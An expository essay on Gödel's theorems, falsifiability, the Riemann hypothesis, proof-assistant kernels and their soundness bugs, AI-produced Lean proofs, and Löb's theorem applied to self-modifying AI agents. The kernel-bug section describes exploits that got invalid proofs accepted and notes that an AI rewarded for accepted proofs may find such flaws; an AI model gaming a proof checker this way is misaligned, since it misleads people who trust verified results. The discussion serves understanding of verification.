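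The truth of Con(PA) does not depend on one's choice of axioms. PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA) proves that a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA exists, but if PA is consistent, there is still no such derivation. Wolchover concludes that the truth of an undecided statement does seem to depend on that choice, because one new axiom may make the statement provable and another may make it refutable. For the continuum hypothesis, this is a serious position in a debate that is still open.

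### A single derivation would refute consistency

Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, so a single derivation of 0 = 1 in T would refute it. Like "all swans are white", Con(T) can be refuted by one case, but no number of successful checks can confirm it, because the next derivation might end in a contradiction. Logicians have found such contradictions in systems proposed by Frege and Quine.

The laws of science are also unprovable in the ordinary sense, since no number of observations guarantees the next one. Popper built his account of science around this fact and said he did not demand final certainty from science. If every unprovable claim were an article of faith, every law of physics would be one.

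The comparison with swans is limited, because a black swan was always possible, whereas a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA is mathematically impossible if PA is consistent. One could object that Con(PA) then has no potential falsifier, and Popper treated "twice two is four" as a statement without empirical content.

Con(PA) supports a prediction that is falsifiable in Popper's sense, namely that a correctly working computer searching through the derivations of PA will never print one that ends in 0 = 1. "The computer has printed such a derivation" is an ordinary report of fact. Mathematicians would repeat the check on other machines, much as physicists repeat a surprising measurement. Con(PA) itself is refutable in a mathematical sense, meaning that if it is false, some finite calculation shows this.

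Every Π1 sentence is refutable in this sense, and Q refutes every false one. A Π1 sentence that is independent of a system containing Q must therefore be true. For example, anyone who proved that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also have proved the conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a list of checks

Some Π1 sentences are hard to recognise. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is defined on the complex numbers. It states that all the non-real zeros of this function lie on a certain line. Nothing in this statement suggests that a single whole number could refute it. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is equivalent to the following claim about every positive whole number n:

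σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) ln H(n).

Here σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, and H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so σ(6) = 12. H(6) is 2.45, exp(2.45) is about 11.59, and ln 2.45 is about 0.896. The right-hand side is therefore about 2.45 + 10.38 = 12.83, and 6 passes. Some other cases are:

| n | σ(n) | Right-hand side, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
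| 6 | 12 | 12.83 |
| 7 | 8 | 15.33 |
| 12 | 28 | 28.32 |
| 5,040 | 19,344 | 19,836 |

For large n, factoring n is a quicker way to find the left-hand side. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains that σ(mn) = σ(m)σ(n) when m and n have no common factor above 1. Since 5,040 is 16 × 9 × 5 × 7, its divisor sum is 31 × 13 × 6 × 8 = 19,344.

The right-hand side involves exponentials and logarithms, which a computer can't calculate exactly but can approximate as closely as needed. If some n violated the inequality, a calculation to enough decimal places would reveal it. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that, for every n and k, checking the inequality for n to k decimal places reveals no violation. A pair of numbers can be coded as one number, so this claim is a Π1 sentence.

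Lagarias based his proof of the equivalence on earlier work by Guy Robin. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, Robin's results imply the inequality for every n above 5,040, and a computer check confirms it for the rest. If the hypothesis is false, infinitely many n violate the inequality.

Checking numbers one after another is a weak test of the hypothesis. Lagarias notes that nearly all numbers satisfy the inequality whether or not the hypothesis is true, and that any counterexample would have to be very large. The inequality is tightest for numbers with many small prime factors, such as 12. If counterexamples exist, at least one belongs to a sparse family of such numbers, called colossally abundant. Consistency claims are similarly hard to test. If we add to PA the false axiom that 1,000,000 is odd, with the number written in strokes, the resulting system has no short derivation of a contradiction,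 so a search through short derivations would not reveal that it is inconsistent.

No amount of checking individual cases can establish the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof can, because it covers every n at once. The claim that all swans are white can't be proved this way. In mathematics, we can therefore know that a statement is true even if checking cases could never confirm it.

### What finite data can settle

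Some general claims cannot be refuted by a single case. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. "There are infinitely many twin primes" means that for every n there is a twin pair above n. This is a Π2 sentence, which begins with "for every" followed by "there is". Checking numbers one by one can neither confirm nor refute it, because any pair found might be the last and any long stretch without twin primes might be followed by another pair.

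Formal learning theory studies which questions one can answer from data that arrive piece by piece. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, philosophers including Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly developed it as a framework for scientific reasoning. Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* classifies hypotheses by how well a method can do in the long run. Suppose an inquirer sees one more item of data each day and must then say whether a hypothesis is true.

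An inquirer testing "all swans are white" can say "yes" until a black swan appears and "no" from then on. Only the "no" is certain. Kelly calls such a hypothesis refutable with certainty. "There is a black swan" is verifiable with certainty, because the inquirer can say "no" until one appears and "yes" from then on.

For twin primes, the inquirer can go through the numbers in order, saying "yes" whenever a new pair turns up and "no" otherwise. If there are only finitely many pairs, the inquirer will eventually say "no" forever, but will never know that the last pair has passed. If there are infinitely many, the inquirer will say "yes" infinitely often. Kelly calls such hypotheses refutable in the limit.

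Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, gives two scientific examples that fit this classification. One is the claim that an undiscovered chemical element lies between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table. A sample would confirm it, but refuting it by searching would require looking everywhere for all time. The other is the cosmological principle, that the universe is roughly uniform on a sufficiently large scale. If space is infinite, one can respond to any irregularity by moving to a larger scale.

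| Claim | Form | What a search through cases can do |
|---|---|---|
| An element lies between nitrogen and oxygen; PA is inconsistent | There is ... | Confirm it, but not refute it |
| All swans are white; PA is consistent; the Riemann hypothesis | For every ... | Refute it, but not confirm it |
| There are infinitely many twin primes; Goodstein's theorem | For every ... there is ... | Neither |
| The universe is uniform on all large enough scales | There is ... such that for every ... | Neither |

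This classification concerns only what one can learn by examining cases. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and that claim has the same form as the one about twin primes. Adding a bound can make a claim refutable. "For every positive n, there is a twin pair between n and 10ⁿ" is a Π1 sentence, because a program can search each of these intervals completely. This sentence also implies that there are infinitely many twin primes.

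We cannot tell whether a counterexample could refute a sentence just from knowing that the sentence is independent of PA. If PA proves only truths, then Con(PA), its negation and Goodstein's theorem are all independent of PA, yet they are in three different rows of the table. The continuum hypothesis is not in the table because it concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers and no numerical search bears on it.

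Even an unfalsifiable claim need not be a matter of faith. Norton argues that falsifiability is the wrong criterion for science, and that claims should be judged by how strongly the evidence supports them. The flat-earth theory and dowsing are falsifiable, but they are bad science. No search could falsify the claim that the missing element exists, but atomic physics gives excellent reasons to reject it, since it shows that the periodic table has no gap there. Norton's criticism of falsifiability as the boundary of science is convincing, but Popper's definition still describes how a theory can conflict with observation.

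### Consistency and informative tests

An inconsistent theory is not falsifiable by Popper's definition, which requires a theory to be compatible with some possible observation reports. An inconsistent theory implies every statement, including both that a needle will move and that it will not, so it contradicts every possible report. No outcome counts against it more than any other. Popper therefore put the search for internal contradictions first among four ways of testing a theory.

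Informative tests therefore require consistency, but they don't require a proof of it. Scientists test a theory by deriving a definite prediction from it and comparing it with what they observe. A hidden contradiction in the mathematics would make the test worthless only if it affected the derivation. In 1734 George Berkeley attacked the calculus of his day because it treated the same quantity first as non-zero and then as zero. Astronomers went on using that calculus to test Newton's theory and learned a great deal, because they did not use the flaw to derive whatever they liked.

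Gödel's second theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency, but anyone can still test the theory's predictions or look for a contradiction in it. The notebook page *Gödel's Theorem* adds that deduction from axioms is not a very common way of reasoning in the sciences, although some parts of physics have axiomatic formulations.

### The regress of premises

Much of the popular reading of Gödel's theorems concerns a problem far older than Gödel. Every proof starts from premises, and trying to prove those premises too either goes on forever, leads in a circle or stops at something unproved. Aristotle discussed this in the fourth century BC and concluded that not all knowledge can come from proof.

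Technically, an axiom of T is provable in T, because the axiom by itself is a one-line derivation. The sentences that Gödel showed to be unprovable are ones that the axioms leave undecided. Briggs's claim that mathematicians accept axioms on faith is a view about axioms, and one could hold or reject it without knowing anything about incompleteness.

Presburger arithmetic is complete, but it still has axioms, and a sceptic can ask why anyone should accept them. The regress therefore arises even for theories to which Gödel's theorems do not apply.

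Marshall's version mixes the two problems by treating a system's consistency as an assumption on which all its theorems rely. But a derivation of 1 + 1 = 2 in PA uses a few axioms about addition and no premise about consistency. If someone found a contradiction in PA, we would have to replace some of its axioms, but 1 + 1 would still be 2. We need to assume that PA is consistent when we argue that a Π1 sentence must be true because PA proves it, without examining the proof.

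Besides this confusion, the religious conclusions typically assume, according to Raatikainen, that Gödel found a sentence that is unprovable in every system, or that his theorems show that mathematical objects exist independently of us, or that minds surpass machines. None of these follows from the theorems. Marshall also applies incompleteness to the universe, arguing that all non-trivial computational systems are incomplete, that the universe is such a system, and that it must therefore depend on something outside it. But in Gödel's sense, a theory is incomplete if it neither proves nor refutes some sentence. The universe is not a set of axioms and does not prove sentences, so it is neither complete nor incomplete in this sense.

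The Rotman Institute of Philosophy describes a milder form of the same confusion at a public debate about whether we live in a simulation. One view there was that mathematics cannot capture the complexity of the physical world because Gödel proved that some things in mathematics are unprovable. A mathematical description can be incomplete in the everyday sense that it leaves out part of a physical situation, but Gödel's theorems are not about that kind of incompleteness.

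### Can undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

A recent physics paper makes a much more technical version of the argument from theories to the world. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, conclude that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a computer simulation. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time are supposed to emerge, would be a consistent formal system with a computable set of axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.
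2. Some true sentences in its language are therefore unprovable in it. Faizal and colleagues say that these correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes.
3. A full account of reality must include these truths, so they add a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can generate, and maintain that nature contains something corresponding to it.
4. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave out this non-algorithmic part of reality.

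If we grant that the final theory is a formal system of this kind, the theorems show that it leaves some sentences undecided, but the rest of step 2 does not follow. A theory's standard Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency statement, which is about derivations. Faizal and colleagues do not show that any fact about a particular black hole is unprovable in the same way.

They also misstate a theorem by the computer scientist Gregory Chaitin when they write that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable in the theory. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. As Raatikainen explains, Chaitin showed that each consistent system has a limit such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds that limit. A very complex sentence can still be trivial to prove, such as "n = n" where n is a number with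 a million random digits.

The main problem is the step from what a theory proves to what a computer can simulate. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells. A live cell survives to the next round if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Computing the next round is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, because the rules are enough to build patterns that carry out any computation.

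We could even build a pattern that searches through the derivations of PA and sends a signal if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, PA cannot prove that the signal will never come. But a computer can run the pattern for as many rounds as we like, even if we don't know whether the signal will ever come.

Showing that the universe cannot be simulated would require finding a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable problem. Redden points out that nobody has shown such a process to be physically possible. The results that Faizal and colleagues cite do not provide one. One of them is that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. This undecidable problem covers infinitely many systems, but a simulation of one universe would only have to calculate what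 happens next in that universe.

Faizal and colleagues support their third step with Lucas's argument that minds are not machines, which the physicist Roger Penrose later defended. Putnam's reply to Lucas applies here too. Without Lucas's argument, the claim that nature contains a non-algorithmic truth predicate is an assumption, and it already includes the conclusion that no algorithm could reproduce nature.

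Redden's objection defeats this argument, but it does not show that the universe can be simulated, because there may be other obstacles. Briggs, who also rejects the argument from incompleteness, thinks simulating a continuous space would require infinite resources.

In Wolchover's column, the physicist Claus Kiefer proposes removing the continuum from physics for a different reason. He argues that a final theory should contain no undecidable statements, and that this is possible only if space and time consist of separate points, at most as many as there are natural numbers. This would keep the continuum hypothesis out of physics, but it would not be enough to avoid undecidability. The Game of Life has only as many cells as there are natural numbers, yet some questions about its patterns are undecidable.

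## What a computer-checked proof guarantees

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. A program can check every step of a derivation, so in 2003 Hales started a project to write out the whole proof for a computer to check, and finished it in 2014.

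He used proof assistants, programs that help a user write a derivation and then check it. The best known are HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, in which Saitou and Noguchi proved Gödel's theorems. Lean's users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

### From a statement to a checked theorem

The user begins by writing a formal statement. *Lean (proof assistant)* gives the example p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which means "if p and q, then q and p". One way to prove it is with a script, a list of instructions such as "assume p ∧ q" and "split the goal into q and p". Another is to write down the proof itself, which in Lean is a single expression:

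fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

This expression, the proof term, is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type, as in many programming languages. A statement is a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that its type is the statement to be proved.

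A large program called the elaborator turns proof scripts into proof terms, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks each term against the rules of the logic. Most bugs outside the kernel therefore do little harm. For example, the August 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) listed a bug in grind, an automatic proof-search tool, that in one case had produced a proof the kernel rejected. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is an ideal task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proofs they write.

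Lean can also list the axioms on which a theorem depends. The three standard ones are the axiom of choice, an axiom that makes equivalent statements equal, and an axiom that lets users treat related objects as equal. An additional axiom appears in the list if the author left a gap marked with the placeholder "sorry", or used an option that settles a calculation by running compiled code outside the kernel. Anyone who relies on a checked theorem should look at this list, since an author could also have added the theorem itself as an axiom.

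### What must hold for a checked theorem to be true

Suppose the list shows only the standard axioms and the kernel has accepted the proof. The theorem is true if four conditions hold:

- The logic is sound. (For Π1 sentences, consistency is enough.)
- The kernel implements the logic, so it accepts only derivations that the rules allow.
- The compiler that produced the kernel's machine code, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.
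- The formal statement says what its readers think it says.

The second incompleteness theorem implies that if Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can derive a standard statement of its consistency in Lean. The theorem doesn't prevent a proof in Lean that Lean's own kernel follows the rules, because a kernel follows the rules if it accepts a text only when the text is a derivation, and this does not imply that no derivation ends in a contradiction.

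Compilers and hardware are engineering concerns, and repeating a check on different machines makes an unnoticed hardware fault very unlikely. No proof can settle whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant, because the author's intention is not a formal object. People have to read the statement and the definitions behind it to judge that. In Lean, for example, 1/0 = 0 is a theorem, because a function must return a value for every input and Mathlib defines division by zero to be 0. A reader who did not know that could misunderstand a theorem about fractions.

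### How builders justify the logic

HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines. Its logic, HOL, starts with a type of truth values and a type of individuals, and builds further types from these, such as the type of functions from one type to another. An axiom of infinity says that there are infinitely many individuals. In 2006 John Harrison, the author of HOL Light, described the logic and a detailed model of the kernel inside HOL Light itself. He then proved two results:

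- HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. This proof uses ordinary HOL.
- Full HOL is consistent. This proof uses HOL with an extra axiom, which provides a much larger type.

Both proofs construct a model. Without the axiom of infinity, one can interpret every type as a finite set, and ordinary HOL has a type large enough to hold all the finite sets this requires. With the axiom, HOL has an infinite type, the type of its subsets, the type of subsets of that, and so on. The model must contain all of these, and no single type in HOL is large enough. By the second incompleteness theorem, if HOL is consistent, no other construction would avoid the extra axiom or something equally strong.

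The first result is evidence against serious mistakes in the kernel, even though it is about a logic nobody wants to use. Mistakes in a kernel usually involve details such as replacing a variable with an expression, and HOL has the same rules for this with or without the axiom of infinity. A serious mistake in these rules would probably have made the weaker logic inconsistent too, and the proof would have failed. Neither result addresses doubts about infinite sets.

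Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions, which later work added. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues extended the guarantee to machine code with Candle, a new implementation of HOL Light. They proved that every theorem Candle outputs is valid in HOL, and their proof covers the kernel, the rest of the program and the compiler that produces the machine code. The proof still assumes that the hardware works and that there are enough sets to interpret HOL, the second of which Gödel's theorem leads one to expect. It was checked in another proof assistant, HOL4, so confidence in it depends partly on HOL4's kernel.

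Lean's logic is much stronger than HOL. It sorts types into levels called universes, each of which is a member of the next. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if a certain extension of ZFC is consistent. For each number n, the extension adds an axiom saying that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals, which provide models of ZFC. Conversely, Lean can construct models of ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals, so Lean is consistent exactly when the extension is.

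Any single proof in Lean uses only finitely many universes, and interpreting them requires only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. For each n, Lean can therefore prove that the part of its logic with n universes is consistent, much as PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove the single statement that these parts are consistent for all n.

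Rocq's kernel compares expressions by calculating their values, so it treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same. The kernel is guaranteed to finish only if these calculations always end, a property called normalisation. Normalisation implies consistency, because calculation would reduce any proof of a contradiction to its simplest form, and the type "False" has no elements in simplest form. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove normalisation for its own logic either.

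MetaCoq, a project led by Matthieu Sozeau, therefore explicitly assumes normalisation and, given that assumption, proves in Rocq that a kernel for most of Rocq's own logic is correct. This division is sensible because the assumption is about a logic that people have studied for decades and that changes slowly, while the proof covers thousands of lines of code in which a programmer could easily make a mistake.

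*Lean4Lean (2024)* describes a similar project for Lean, a second kernel written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel. Because it is written in Lean, one can also use Lean to prove theorems about it. By 2024 its developers had begun to prove that the kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic, and they have since proved parts of it correct.

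### Kernels that accepted a contradiction

In 2020 Sozeau and colleagues reported that Coq had averaged about one critical bug a year. One of them, reported in 2015, affected types defined by listing more than 256 possible values. A component that speeds up calculations treated two different values of such a type as equal, which gives a contradiction.

Several bugs of this kind were found in Lean in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

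The next bug did affect comparator. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

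The bug involved definitions that refer to themselves through another type, such as "a tree is a node with a list of trees". If that other type had a parameter that its definition never used, the kernel did not check what the user had put there, so it could accept an ill-formed expression. According to Lean, an independent kernel called nanoda did not have this bug. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda also accepted the disproof. Kumar had included a second trick that exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda.

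The August release fixed at least three more soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The fault was in a function outside the kernel for cutting up strings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

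None of these bugs shows that Lean's logic is inconsistent. The Collatz "disproof" breaks Lean's rules, so someone who applied them correctly by hand would reject it. Fixing the kernel did not change the rules, and earlier proofs that had not exploited the bug remained valid.

If the logic is inconsistent, even a correct kernel can accept a proof of a contradiction. The philosopher Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard used the theory's own rules to derive a contradiction. Martin-Löf had to change the logic. Lean and Rocq use a hierarchy of universes to prevent this paradox.

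The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the standard reason, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This argument works well for honest mistakes but is weaker when somebody is looking for bugs, since Kumar's proof needed only one flaw in each kernel. An AI system that is rewarded for every accepted proof may find such flaws without anyone intending it to. Events in 2026 showed that Kleppmann was too optimistic in 2025 when he wrote that it was virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker.

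Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more kernels and to test them harder. By late November 2026, Lean's public test site listed 36 checkers, including ones written in COBOL and TeX. Its test suite contained 97 invalid proofs, many based on known kinds of bug. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but a few of the less mature checkers still accepted some.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

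On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). No human could read it all, so confidence in the proof depended on the computer checks.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's release. The formal statement had to be right, the code had to compile, it had to prove exactly that statement, and the proof had to avoid exploiting a flaw in Lean.

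Alpöge did not write the formal statement. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. In words, it says:

If ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s that is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which Riemann's conjecture excludes. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value there, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. The formal statement excludes this point with the condition s ≠ 1, though the assigned value is not zero, so the condition doesn't change the statement's meaning. A formal statement can be wrong in details like this, and specialists had checked this statement before anybody had a proof.

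To make sure that Alpöge had proved this statement and not a similar one, the communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file, which contains the proof but no executable code. The official kernel and several other kernels then checked the export. Malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with these checks.

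According to the joint statement in IT之家, a formal proof that assumes set theory shows that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, never accept an invalid derivation. Such a proof protects against a deliberate exploit much better than running another ordinary kernel does. The proof has to assume something, because a checker that covers all of Lean's logic and never accepts a contradiction can exist only if that logic is consistent.

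Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published detailed records of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and passed the kernel, and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes. Lean4Lean reached its limit on calculation steps in five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

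The five theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The generalisation covers all Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The result has no numerical bound, whereas earlier computer searches had checked only finitely many zeros.

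Although Lean's logic is strong, someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as long as they believe the logic is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, by results such as Lagarias's inequality, and Lean's logic covers the ordinary mathematics used to prove the equivalence. A consistent system with enough arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentences, so if Lean's logic is consistent and proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true.

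The Lean checks do not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* cites the mathematician James Maynard, who pointed out that somebody still has to extract the essential ideas from the enormous text of the proof.

Other recent proofs are similar in size. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in eleven days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to write such a proof, compiled and checked Anthropic's himself.

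OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows why the formal statement needs checking separately from the proof. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean's kernel and checkers that community members had written, but that mathematicians disputed whether the theorem answers the original question. Running the proof through more kernels would not settle that dispute, because they would all check it against the same formal statement.

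### Proofs about software

A proof assistant can also prove that a program meets a specification. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale (2025)*, verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof, published in 2009, showed that the C code does everything a complete specification of the system's behaviour requires and nothing the specification rules out. It assumed that the C compiler, some assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

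Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Anthropic did this with Theorem, a verification company. Many libraries already come with fuzz tests, small programs that run them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls the library. Rocq checked the proofs.

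A typical theorem from the project is that a particular test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a stated size. Fuzzing cannot establish this even for small inputs, since there are more than 10^2,400 possible inputs of 1,000 bytes. The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They cover only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They do not show that a library gives the right answers, or that it is safe on larger inputs or in a program that uses it differently from the test.

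Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which testers had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and then proved the property for the corrected code.

Comparing this project with seL4 by the number of programs exaggerates the progress, because showing that a program never makes a memory error is much easier than showing that it does everything it should. The drop in effort is still remarkable, since few projects could ever have devoted years of expert work to a proof. Gödel's theorems have not been the obstacle at any point. Each theorem about these programs covers a finite number of inputs, and if the program stops on all of them, a long enough calculation could in principle check every case.

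AI systems have proved stronger properties of smaller programs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing data with the translation always returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). A later version, which Lean presented in June, replaces this fixed limit with one the user chooses.

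This guarantee is useful because a compression program that corrupts files is worse than none. But two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it does not show that the compressed data are smaller. It also does not cover decompressing a damaged or malicious file, since such a file need not have come from the compressor.

Attackers look for these omissions. In 2026 a tester who examined a program with Lean proofs found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. The runtime is separate from the kernel, so the bug gave no reason to doubt the proofs.

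A proof can also cover a different version of a program from the one people run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Lean has checked the protocol's main security properties, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code. FlashProve's developers do not promise that the three agree, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand.

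## AI systems that must trust their own or their successors' proofs

People decide whether to trust a proof assistant that checks a program. An AI system that rewrites its own code or builds its own replacement may have to make that kind of decision itself. If it acts only on proofs, it needs a general reason to accept what its successor will prove. The obvious candidate is a reflection principle for a formal theory T, the scheme "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb determined exactly which instances of this scheme T can prove.

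### Löb's theorem

If T is sound, every instance of □A → A is true. Some instances are also easy to prove. PA proves "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", because it proves 1 + 1 = 2 and a conditional follows from its conclusion. According to Löb's theorem, T proves no other instances:

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

For example, PA does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true", because it does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

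The proof uses the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions, D1 to D3. Suppose that T ⊢ □A → A. Applying the lemma to the formula "if T proves the sentence with code x, then A" gives a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). Then:

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → A). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → A), by D2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 and D2 again.
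5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption that T ⊢ □A → A.
8. T ⊢ L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. T ⊢ □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, it proves that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

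In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that T proves equivalent to its own provability is itself provable in T. Löb's theorem implies that it is, because T proves □H → H.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same argument can make standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. Logics of knowledge usually include counterparts of D1 to D3 and the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A" for every A. If the language also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's argument proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Logics of belief usually lack that axiom, but many assume that the agent's beliefs are consistent, which leads to a contradiction in the same way.

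### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that build their own successors. They studied "tiling" agents, whose successors keep the same goals and way of making decisions, like a tile repeated across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines the Löbian obstacle as such an agent's inability to prove that its successors' conclusions will be true.

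Suppose a gas tank's controller has only one action, opening a valve. Let S be the claim that, in a mathematical model of the tank, the pressure never exceeds a set limit while the valve is open. The controller (the parent) acts only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor, which is programmed to search the proofs in T and open the valve if it finds a proof of S.

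Building the successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that the successor will open the valve only if S is true. The natural argument is:

1. If the successor opens the valve, then T proves S. This follows from its program.
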